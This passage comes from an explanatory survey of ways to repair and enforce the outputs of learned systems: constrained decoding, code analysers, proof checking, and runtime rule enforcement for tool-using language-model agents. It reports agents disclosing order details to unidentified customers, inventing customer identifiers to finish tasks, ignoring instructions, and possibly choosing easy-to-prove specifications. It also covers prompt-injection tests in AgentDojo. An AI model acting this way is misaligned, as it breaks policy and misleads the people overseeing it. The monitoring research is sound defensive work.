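Adding the filter to a trained network could also do harm. A network trained on 10,000 examples reached the goal in 90 of 108 flights without the filter and in only 60 with it. Some drones stopped in a bend, where their sensor readings no longer changed, so the network kept producing the same output and the filter kept reducing it to zero. With the full set of about 83,000 examples, the drone reached the goal 102 times with or without the filter. This suggests that a filter works best as a repair for a network that already performs well.

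Findeisen and colleagues prove clearance only for the motion their model predicts. When they added wind gusts, some drones left the safe region even though every acceleration satisfied the filter's condition.

A filter also needs accurate information about the current situation. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports tests of driving controllers in 54 simulated scenarios. With perfect information about the car's surroundings, all 54 ended safely. When a learned perception system supplied the information, 45 ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane. A program that corrected the perception system's output during the drive prevented 33 of these failures. In the other 12, the perception errors fell outside the range estimated from data, and the safety theorem covers only errors within that range.

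## Repairing text and code written by language models

An ACAS Xu network chooses among five options, so a correction layer can check its whole output. A language model writes pages of text, and a program can usually check only part of what matters in them, most easily the form.

### Forcing a valid format

Software that uses a language model often needs the output in a fixed format such as JSON, a notation for data records. Suppose the refund shop needs a decision and the number of the rule that justifies it, as in `{"decision": "refuse", "rule": 4}`. If the model leaves out a bracket or adds a friendly remark, the shop's program can't read the record.

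Constrained decoding prevents this while the model is writing. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record. It masks all the others, which means that it sets their probabilities to zero, and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, describe the step as follows. If the model gives token $a$ the probability $\pi(a)$, and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

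$$q(a) = \frac{\pi(a)}{\alpha} \ \text{ for } a \in A, \qquad q(a) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}, \qquad \text{where } \alpha = \sum_{a \in A} \pi(a).$$

Every record the model completes is then valid, whatever its weights, so this is a guarantee about the repair step. The model can still hit a length limit halfway through a record. A company that rents its model can use the method only if the provider offers it.

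Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small open models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, 79% to 100% of outputs had a valid format, depending on the model, and with constraints, all of them did. The constraints also corrected some content. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, and the constraints forced them to write numbers, which were correct.

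Other errors remained. For a task that called for a web search and an email, the smallest model produced a valid record that contained only the search. Another model produced both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

### How masking changes the answer

Masking can also change which answer the model gives. Suppose the shop's model begins with "approve" 60% of the time and "refuse" 40% of the time. It then writes a valid rule number 90% of the time after "refuse" but only 10% of the time after "approve", because it can seldom produce a rule that supports approval.

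| Method | Valid approval | Valid refusal | Invalid record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| Discard invalid records and try again | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Mask token by token | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The mask allows either first word, because both can lead to a valid record. After "approve", it forces the model to write some rule number. In nine out of ten approvals, the model writes the number only because of the mask. Generating new records until one is valid avoids this, but takes 2.4 attempts on average here and far more when valid records are rare.

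This distortion is consistent with the proof in *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) that masking never makes the right answer less likely, provided that the answer fits the format and that the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. In the shop, masking raises the probability of a valid refusal from 36% to 40%. The theorem compares masking with no constraint, under which most records are useless, but not with trying again. It also doesn't apply if, for example, the format allows only rules 1 to 9 and the right one is rule 12.

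In practice, constraining a model's output often changes its reasoning. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve $3(2x-1) = 81$ and required a record containing only the answer. The model answered 27, which is the value of $2x-1$. When it could write a free draft before filling in the record under constraint, it correctly answered 14. Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%. Some of that gain probably comes from working out the answer first, rather than from the constraint distorting the output less.

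In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effects of requesting a format and masking separately. In six open-weight models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the recent closed models they tested lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. But when a mask forced GPT-5.4-nano to write its mathematics answers in XML, another data format, its accuracy fell by 59 points, while with JSON it rose slightly.

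### Redacting card numbers

A company may also want to keep certain strings out of the text. Payment card numbers suit a fixed edit because they follow a published pattern. Most have 16 digits, and the last is a check digit. To test a number, a program doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, and the total must be a multiple of ten. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, which programmers use for testing, the total is 30.

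The repair template finds every run of exactly 16 digits that passes this test, with or without spaces or hyphens, and replaces the first 12 digits with asterisks. The result contains no string that matches the pattern, whatever the model wrote. About one in ten 16-digit order numbers passes the test by chance, so the template will sometimes mask an order number in a harmless message.

The pattern misses a card number that the model writes in words, writes with a letter between the digits, or splits between two messages. It also misses American Express numbers, which have 15 digits. The company can add a pattern for those, but a customer can still get around the template by asking the model to write the digits backwards.

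Nguyen, Silva and colleagues suggest using masks to keep out prohibited words and patterns, though they have tried this only in a preliminary experiment. A mask that blocks only the final digit of a card number is useless, because anyone can compute that digit from the other 15. The program has to hold back all the digits until it has checked whether they form a card number, much as an edit automaton holds back a refund until the log entry arrives. If the task doesn't require card numbers, it's safer to remove them from the model's input.

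### Analysers for model-written code

The Solidity method applies directly when the output is a program, and developers who use it inherit the analyser's errors. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) describes a manual review of 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for a task that invites one particular weakness. The reviewers found that weakness in 39% of the programs. Of the vulnerable programs, the analysers CodeQL and Semgrep caught 34% and 54% respectively.

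Semgrep passed 60% of all programs, almost the same share as the reviewers, but only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. When both analysers had to agree, as in ContractFix's vote, 76% of their reports were genuine, but they caught only 30% of the vulnerable programs. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a test with a wider gap between tool and human findings, in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of GitHub Copilot's code samples and human inspectors found it in 74%.

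Studies of repair loops built on such analysers report large gains. Blyth, Licorish and Treude (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, fed warnings from two Python analysers back to GPT-4o and cut security issues from over 40% to 13% within ten rounds. Warnings can fall because the code is safer, because it avoids the patterns the analyser checks for, or because it no longer works as intended. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (2025) tested security and functionality on the same programs and found that four leading methods for securing generated code often sacrificed functionality.

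*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measures these effects separately. In its method, Steering, Semgrep runs after every line the model writes. If Semgrep raises a warning, the program around the model deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and a ready-made recommendation to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The paper compares Steering with FDSP, in which the model writes several candidate fixes for each report from the analyser Bandit, and with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own code without an analyser.

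The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of their three models, on 73 tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions.

| Method | Works | Secure | Works and is secure | Works and has no warnings | Text generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8× |
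| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7× |

Steering made working programs without warnings 47 percentage points more common, but working, secure programs only 12 points more common. Self-Refine did about as well on the second measure without an analyser, though it generated over ten times as much text. The two weaker models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, didn't benefit. Working programs without warnings became significantly more common in all 12 comparisons across the three models and four analyser-guided methods, but the security assessment showed a significant gain in only two.

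A language model made that assessment, which is hard for people too. Two experts agreed on only 66% of a sample of 50 programs, and the model agreed with each of them somewhat more often. Noise in these assessments can hide real improvements, so two out of 12 may be too low.

Another benchmark, BaxBench, avoids this problem by running each program as a web server and attacking it. The task requires the server to accept connections from outside its container, but one of Semgrep's rules flags that setting. The prompt included an instruction to ignore any recommendation that conflicted with the task, but the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the server unreachable. Human developers tend to ignore false alarms, which leaves working code intact. With Steering, successful attacks on DeepSeek's servers fell from 32% to 22%, but the share of servers that both worked and resisted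 attack also fell, from 39% to 29%.

Some kinds of repair worked well, especially those closest to a template. One rule requires a safer library for reading XML files, which usually means changing little more than the library's name. DeepSeek fixed 30 of 99 cases and broke the program in 2. Another rule forbids `eval`, which runs text as code, and removing it usually means restructuring the surrounding code. DeepSeek fixed 21 of 33 cases and broke none, while the larger Qwen model fixed 2 of 63 and broke 23. A stronger model can therefore make repairs that are too varied for a template, and current models are stronger still.

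Better repair doesn't help with faults that the analyser misses. On a third set of tasks, the two analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. Security tests are a better check where they exist. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) describes a loop that accepts a repair only after running tests. A second round of repair fixed more faults than a single pass, and no Python program lost any function. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model edited the wrong part of the code.

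### Replacing the analyser with a proof

A proof can cover every input, unlike a set of tests. A proof checker such as Lean takes a program, a statement about it and a proof, and verifies each step of the proof. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so it works well for language models, which now write machine-checked proofs at scale. If a proof is wrong, the checker rejects it, and the model can revise the proof or the program and try again.

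A proof of this kind removes most of the doubt about soundness that surrounds an analyser like Securify. The checker could still have a fault, or the proof could rest on an unproved assumption, though Lean can list the assumptions. A failed proof attempt is less informative, because the program may be wrong or the model may just not have found the proof.

Somebody still has to write the statement. Suppose a model writes a new `refund` function. Let $b$ be the table of balances before the call and $b'$ the table afterwards, let $c$ be the caller, and let $a$ be the amount the function pays. The condition $a \le b(c)$ looks sensible, since nobody should receive more than their balance. But a function that always pays zero satisfies it. A better specification is

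$$a = b(c), \qquad b'(c) = 0, \qquad b'(d) = b(d) \ \text{ for every other customer } d.$$

This rules out the useless function. It rules out reentrancy only if the formal description of Ethereum allows the recipient of a payment to call back into the contract. It also doesn't show whether the customer was entitled to a refund.

If the model can choose the statement to be proved as well as the program, it can pick one that is easy to prove. A person therefore needs to fix the statement beforehand and make sure the model doesn't change it. A statement of three equations is much quicker to read than a long program, but the reader has to notice what is missing from it.

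### Repairing the specification itself

Many people who know what a system should do can't write formal logic, so it's tempting to have a model write the specification too. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, built a system that translates English requirements into linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, "the sensor must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle" becomes

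$$\mathbf{G}(q \to \mathbf{F}\,s),$$

where $q$ means that the sensor has detected an obstacle, $s$ that it calibrates, $\mathbf{G}$ "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ "eventually".

The language model first uses constrained decoding to write the requirement in a restricted form of English, and an ordinary program converts this into a formula. A checker called Spot then tests whether at least one run of the system could satisfy the formula and at least one could violate it. If the conversion or either test fails, the pipeline attempts a repair.

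The system first tries template repairs, which add or remove a bracket, insert a missing "and", or change "eventual" to "eventually". It accepts the first edit that makes the sentence readable. If none works, a small neural network proposes changes to the sentence's structure.

A repaired formula can pass Spot's tests and still have the wrong meaning. Suppose the model writes "not (alarm and motor" without the closing bracket. Either adding the bracket at the end or adding it after "alarm" produces a formula that passes, but the first means that the alarm and the motor are never on together, while the second means that the alarm is off and the motor is on.

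Quansah and Bonnah tested the system on about 22,000 requirements from 13 fields, such as aerospace and medical devices. About 10.5% of the outputs needed repair, and the system recovered 87.3% of these. They also compared each formula's meaning with that of a reference formula. Of the repaired formulas, 18.4% matched, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair. Quansah and Bonnah suggest that the outputs needing repair came from harder requirements, so the lower match rate doesn't show that the repairs damaged the meaning.

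The repairs did turn visible failures into hidden ones. Without repair, the system would have rejected these outputs, and the user would have known that the translation had failed. With repair, about 1.7% of all outputs became correct formulas, and about 7.5% became wrong formulas that pass every check. (When Quansah and Bonnah switched the repair module off, they measured a somewhat larger benefit, 3.7 percentage points.)

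The model is small, and a current one would probably translate many more requirements correctly, but Spot would be no better at detecting the remaining errors. The system can also translate a formula back into plain English for an engineer to compare with the original requirement. This seems a more promising way to catch formulas with the wrong meaning than another logic check.

### Replacing a worked answer

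Ordinary prose rarely comes with a reference formula. Some repairs delete doubtful claims. For example, *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) deletes statements it cannot verify. Replacing an answer also risks discarding a correct one.

*Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (Xia, 2026) counts both the wrong answers that a repair fixes and the right answers that it breaks. In the main test, DeepSeek-V4-flash solved all but 58 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Simple programs then flagged 508 of its solutions for warning signs, such as faulty arithmetic or an unused number from the problem.

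For each of these, the stronger DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote up to three new solutions, with the old one and the warnings in front of it. The system kept the old answer unless a new solution passed a set of fixed tests. Among other things, an equation in the solution had to support the final answer. Xia compared this with simpler ways of using the stronger model:

| Method | Wrong answers fixed (of 58) | Right answers broken (of 1,261) | Final accuracy |
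|---|---|---|---|
| Solve every problem again | 13 | 47 | 93.0% |
| Solve the flagged problems again | 13 | 7 | 96.1% |
| Solve the flagged problems up to three times and apply the tests | 12 | 3 | 96.3% |
| Guarded repair | 17 | 0 | 96.9% |

The original accuracy was 95.6%, so solving everything again made the results worse, even with a stronger model. A developer who counted only the 13 fixed answers would have considered this a success. The second and third methods also improved accuracy overall, but some users would have lost a correct answer.

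Guarded repair made no right answers wrong in this run, but it did change a few when Xia repeated the repairs. Even with zero cases in 1,319 problems, the true rate could still be as high as 0.23%. The tests check whether a solution is internally consistent, which is weaker than checking whether it answers the question. In a problem about a juggler, the system accepted a new solution that counted two balls caught by the crowd as if the juggler still had them. The arithmetic was correct, but the solution gave 6 instead of 4.

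The tests also rejected correct solutions that the stronger model produced for eight of the 58 wrong answers. Looser tests would accept more of these, but loosening them can also do harm. When Xia removed the rule about supporting equations, the system accepted two more solutions in total, but it fixed two fewer wrong answers and broke two right ones.

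## Blocking and repairing the actions of language-model agents

An agent's tool calls are much easier to check than its prose. Suppose a customer wants to return a camera to an online shop. The agent may write "Let me look into that for you", which doesn't commit it to anything definite. But to get the order's details, it has to produce a call like `get_order_details(order_id="W8855135")`. The call has a name from a fixed list and arguments of known types, and it has no effect until the surrounding program executes it. That program can also keep a history of earlier calls and their results, and read the shop's database.

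A program can determine exactly whether a proposed call follows a rule if the answer depends only on the call, the history and the database. This is true of "cancel only bookings made within the last 24 hours" but not of "be considerate to upset customers".

### From a written rule to a blocked call

The camera return is a task from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer. The agent receives a written policy, which for the shop requires it to confirm the customer's identity, by email address or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave this task to an agent while another language model judged its actions. The agent immediately fetched the order and disclosed the order details to a customer who hadn't identified herself.

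Their own system, Agent-C, replaces the judge with a solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true. A developer first writes the policy as rules in a small formal language. For customers who give an email address, the rule is that `find_user_id_by_email` must come before `get_order_details`, and that the customer number it returns must belong to the order's owner. Agent-C translates this into logic. Let $c_t$ be the tool called at step $t$, $o_t$ the order number in the call and $r_t$ the result. Apart from two checks for failed lookups and missing orders, the formula is

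$$\forall t\,\big(c_t = \text{get\_order\_details} \Rightarrow \exists t' < t:\ c_{t'} = \text{find\_user\_id\_by\_email} \,\wedge\, r_{t'} = \text{owner}(o_t)\big).$$

The history doesn't show who owns an order, so the tool's developer supplies a read-only function that fetches the owner from the database.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C proceeds as follows:

1. Check the types of the arguments and fetch the facts that the rules need.
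2. Add the proposed call to the end of the history.
3. Ask the solver whether this longer history can satisfy the rules, given some possible continuation.
4. If it can, execute the call. If not, discard the call and have the model generate another.
5. After a fixed number of failures, give the model an error message instead of a result.

In the camera task, this could lead to the following decisions:

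| Proposed call | Customer identified so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Get order W8855135 | Nobody | Block |
| Find the customer by email | Nobody | Execute |
| Get order W8855135 | The order's owner | Execute |
| Get another customer's order | The owner of W8855135 | Block |

With an open-weight model, Agent-C uses constrained decoding. It rewinds the text to the start of the call and makes the same mistake less likely on the next attempt. With a model accessed through an API, it usually lacks the probabilities this requires and has to prompt again from the beginning. When Kamath and colleagues tried both methods on the shop tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the agent finished 42.1% of tasks with rewinding and 36.5% with new prompts. Rewinding also generated 40% less text. In both cases the model writes the replacement call without a template, so the call obeys the rules but may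 not help the customer.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the history complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. The proof is short because the algorithm can return a call only after the solver has approved it. If the solver reaches its two-minute limit without an answer, Agent-C blocks the call. The proof doesn't involve the model's weights, so the guarantee is about the repair step. It assumes that no other process changes the database in the meantime.

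Rules that require a later action are harder to enforce. Agent-C can express the rule "after opening a file, close it", and the solver will approve the opening because some continuation closes the file. If the agent then stops without closing it, Agent-C can only end the run in an error state, and the theorem about whole runs doesn't cover runs that end this way. Liveness properties impose this limit on every monitor.

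### What other rule languages can express

Some policies concern where information came from. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which records messages, tool calls and results as a graph of what may have influenced what. Its rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. One of them blocks an email to an outsider if the email draws on both an untrusted document and confidential data:

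`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

Further rules define the terms. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. This definition is recursive, so it covers chains of any length, such as when one agent summarises a document for a second agent, which then writes the email. Agent-C's rules are not recursive, and each one relates a fixed number of calls. FORGE can also deny an action because something is missing, such as an approval. The identity rule fits this form because it denies a request for an order if no earlier lookup returned the order's owner.

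Nobody can observe which parts of the input a model used, so FORGE counts everything the agent has read as a possible influence. Once the agent has read both the untrusted document and the confidential file, the rule above blocks every later email to an outsider, even one that only confirms a meeting time. The same kind of over-approximation causes false alarms in contract analysers.

Datalog always produces an answer from a finite set of facts, whereas Agent-C's solver can run out of time. FORGE bases its decision on what has happened so far, so it has no equivalent of Agent-C's rules about later steps. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes that the system intercepts every relevant action, the recorded facts are accurate, and the policy expresses what its author intended.

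*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's whole plan before the agent acts. The agent writes its plan as a short program with branches, and Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks every path through it. In an airline example, the plan looks up a reservation, cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and otherwise refuses. The airline also forbids cancellation once the customer has taken any of the flights. Dafny rejects the plan because it can cancel without checking this. The model then has up to eight attempts to repair the plan.

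Soteria's approach is closer to the Solidity method than any other that works with language models' actions, because the plan is a small program with named operations. Its rules specify the order of calls and where values come from. For example, a refund amount must come from the reservation record, so the model can't make it up. The rules can also require later steps, such as reading a file back after writing it, and Dafny checks that every path that ends successfully includes that step.

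The model that carries out the plan can still depart from it, so Soteria also checks each call at run time. With verified plans alone, 80% of runs with GPT-5.4-mini and 58% of runs with Gemini 3 Flash complied with the airline's rules. Adding the run-time check raised compliance to 100% for both models.

### Compliance and finished tasks

An agent can comply with most rules by doing nothing, so Kamath and colleagues also counted the tasks it finished correctly without breaking a rule.

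| Model and domain | Runs that complied, without → with Agent-C | Tasks finished in compliance, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, shop | 23.5% → 100% | 11.3% → 42.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

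The theorem predicts the 100% figures, because Kamath and colleagues measured compliance with the same rules that Agent-C enforces. The last column is more informative. With Agent-C, the weaker models finished far more tasks, while the stronger ones gained only a few points. In the airline tasks, Agent-C prevented violations in 30% of Claude's runs, but the share of tasks finished in compliance rose by only 1.5 points. Most of those runs therefore became harmless failures, which is still an improvement, though customers would notice little difference.

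Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 shop tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Claude carried out 29% of these without Agent-C and none with it. With Qwen3-32B, the checks increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

Much simpler checks can also help. *Reason Less, Verify More* tested gates, short functions that read the database and either allow a call or reject it with a reason. The airline's tools execute any well-formed call, including a cancellation that the policy forbids. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the database ended up wrong without any error message. Four gates raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, where success means only that the final database is correct. A repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks it got right in all five attempts rose from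 8% to 26%. For the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody repeated that test.

Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from the gate that checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. It blocked 161 calls, all correctly. In one task, the customer lies about the booking to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents without the gate almost always made the cancellation, but the gate, which checks the database, never allowed it. The gate for baggage changes blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. On a small set of shop tasks, where the tools already enforce many of their own conditions, the gates did not help.

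Blocking an action doesn't show the agent what to do instead. In one airline task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. Soteria addresses this by showing the agent the remaining steps of its verified plan. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of tasks finished in compliance rose from 46.5% to 90.4% for the shop tasks and from 52% to 88% for the airline tasks. Not all of this gain comes from enforcement, because the model learns from the plan what to do next as well as what to avoid. With Soteria, each airline task cost about $0.80 instead of $0.32.

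The gains were smaller on Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks with files and documents. Without enforcement, Opus finished 30.2% of the tasks but finished only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria, it finished 18.6%, all without a violation, so compliant completions rose but total completions fell.

### When the verifier is a language model

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much less encouraging results on τ-bench. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. The agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which is the "tax" in the title.

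The verifier was the same small language model as the agent, either GPT-OSS-20B or the even smaller GLM-4-9B. It read each proposed action and either approved it or gave a reason for rejecting it. After three rejections in a row, the program accepted the last proposal anyway. This hardly affected the results, since it happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier, and counting those runs as failures would have changed the outcome of only one.

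The comparison with unguarded agents is more revealing:

| Model and domain | Tasks finished, without → with verifier | Tasks finished in compliance, without → with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Almost no task ended in compliance even without the verifier, so blocking cannot have caused the low rate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* attributes the low rate to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block, but the unguarded agents did no better. In runs without tool errors, rejections seem to have lowered completion only slightly, as agents finished 18.7% of the runs with a rejection and 21.3% of those without. The gap was wider in runs with tool errors, where agents finished 7.7% with a rejection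 and 13.1% without.

Most of the violations were invented identifiers. In one unguarded run, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this and the agent finished the task. The verifier was unlikely to stop such calls because its instructions told it to approve every customer search, which the agent needs to identify anyone. This probably explains how the verifier could have a 94% interception rate while nearly every finished task contained a violation. That rate can't include most of the invented identifiers that Sah and colleagues counted afterwards.

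With Agent-C, Qwen3-8B finished 42.1% of the shop tasks while complying with the rules. It is smaller than both of Sah and colleagues' models, so model size doesn't explain the difference in results. Agent-C compares the result of the lookup with the owner of the order, so an invented name fails the check unless it happens to match. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies used different rules and simulated customers, and some of Agent-C's successes might count as violations under Sah and colleagues' rules. But the contrast suggests that a block works better when an exact check of the relevant fact triggers it.

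Sah and colleagues suggest such a check but did not test it. A program would reject any identifier that doesn't appear in data the agent has already retrieved. It would need only the proposed call and the history, with no judgement from a model. A practical version would also have to accept identifiers that the customer supplied.

### Translating written policy into rules

Exact checks require someone to turn the written policy into exact rules, and small errors are easy to make. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues' rule tests whether the payment method is the original one or has "gift_card" in its identifier. They call this a faithful translation, but the rule doesn't check whether the gift card belongs to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, the rule would allow a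 refund to a stranger's card.

Language models can also write the rules by translating an agent's policy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls this step the field's bottleneck because, in one benchmark, only 24.8% of translations by GPT-4o without special training had the right meaning, and only 34.2% did for the best model trained for the task. These results are weak evidence of how well a current model would translate an agent's policy, because both models are old and were describing planning problems, such as which objects to move where, rather than a shop's policies. The more lasting problem is that 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were valid in form, so a syntax check would have passed nearly all the wrong ones.

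Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules from the shop's policy. The generated rules differed from the handwritten ones, mostly by adding unnecessary checks, but Qwen3-8B's results were the same to two decimal places with either set. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one policy and one set of tasks, and those tasks may never have involved a case where the two sets of rules differed.

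He and colleagues combined both approaches. A model drafted the rules, then people compared them with the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. Each set ended up with 24 to 41 formulas. They still found wrong and missing rules later, when they examined the agents' runs, so an operator should probably expect to correct the rules after seeing how agents behave.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro to turn a policy into rules in Cedar, a language for access permissions. An ordinary program then looks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second language model judges whether the rules match the policy's text. Gemini uses their criticisms to revise the rules until they pass.

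Mondl and colleagues tried this on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Other researchers had written exact checks by hand for 23 of the rules. To match those checks, Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy some conditions from the handwritten code. When applied to recorded runs, the new rules blocked between 94% and 100% of those in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that the new rules cover more of the policy.

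But these percentages include ordinary tasks in which nobody was trying to misuse the agent. A single rule forbidding all changes would have scored 100%. Mondl and colleagues did not measure whether an agent could still do its job, though they warn that overly strict rules lead developers to switch the protection off. One rule requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before each change, and another requires it to get confirmation. Each rejected 416 calls, which suggests that both rejected every attempted change, perhaps because the recorded runs contained nothing that could satisfy them.

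### What the log has to record

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied rules such as "no irreversible action without earlier approval" to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test in which agents handle email, travel and bank accounts, sometimes with malicious instructions hidden in the data. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs, including 79.2% of the harmless banking runs.

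None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so the rules flagged every payment, deletion or other risky action, just as a plain list of forbidden tools would have. A better parser would not have helped, because the user in AgentDojo sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where customers send about seven messages per conversation, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain clear permission before the agent changes anything.

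More specific facts make better rules possible. Kekatos and colleagues replaced a rule that flagged all bank transfers with one that flags a transfer only if the recipient has never appeared in the account's data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Other rules depend on when events happened. If a customer's consent lasts 24 hours, an agent may export the customer's data 12 hours after the consent but not 48 hours after. Kekatos and colleagues examined three collections of attack recordings, and none contains timestamps.

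They propose that every log entry should have twelve fields:

- the time, the session and who acted
- the tool, the kind of action, the object and the recipient
- the source of the data and how far to trust it
- the approval that the action relies on
- the state before and after the action

The program that executes the tools has these facts at the moment of the call, so recording them would cost little.

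Approvals need more thought than the other fields because customers usually give them in ordinary prose. None of τ-bench's 26 tools records one. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed` to record approvals, and Agent-C's rules can require a call to it before a change. But the agent makes that call, so the rule establishes only that the agent recorded a confirmation. If the agent misread "I'm not sure" as a yes, the log would contain an approval the customer never gave. A shop could avoid this by showing the customer the proposed change and an accept button, and having the website record the click.

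## Editing a network's weights to meet a specification

Instead of blocking an agent's bad calls one by one, a developer can try to change the model that proposes them. In the strict form of weight repair, called provable repair, an engineer states a condition $\varphi$ and a set $X$ of inputs. A program then looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ to the weights $w$ that makes the network satisfy the condition on every input in $X$:

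$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(x, f_{w+\Delta}(x)) \ \text{ for every } x \in X.$$

This resembles a repair template. The problem keeps the same form from case to case, and the engineer fills in the inputs and their required outputs. Keeping the change small is meant to preserve the network's behavior on all other inputs, which the formula does not include.

Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on the faulty examples, may also correct all of them. But if it fails, nobody can tell whether no repair exists or the training settings were wrong. Model editors such as ROME write one fact into a language model, for example that a company has a new chief executive. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these editors heuristic because they offer no formal guarantee that the edit is correct. An editor starts from a single prompt and its new answer. *REPTRAN*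 (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) explains that a repair tool instead starts from a set of inputs that the network gets wrong in the same way, and that the repair should extend to new inputs with the same fault.

### Two copies of the weights

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, explain why such repairs are hard to compute with a very small network. For inputs $x \ge 0$, it computes

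$$f(x) = -\max(0,\, ax) + \max(0,\, bx - 1), \qquad a = b = 1.$$

Each "max" is a unit that passes its value along when it is on and outputs zero when it is off. The network gives −0.5 for $x = 0.5$ and −1 for $x = 1.5$. Suppose the first output should lie between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0.

The weight $b$ affects both how steeply the second unit rises and where it turns on. With $b = 1$ it turns on at $x = 1$, and with $b = 2$ at $x = 0.5$. So if the input is fixed and a weight varies, the graph of the output against that weight bends wherever a unit turns on or off. In a large network, a repair program would have to consider a huge number of on-off combinations, and repairing even one layer exactly is NP-hard (no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case).

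Sotoudeh and Thakur's solution is a decoupled network, which holds two copies of the weights. One copy keeps the original weights and only determines which units are on. The other computes the values, and the repair changes only this copy. At $x = 0.5$, only the first unit is on, and at $x = 1.5$ both are, whatever the repair does. The requirements therefore become

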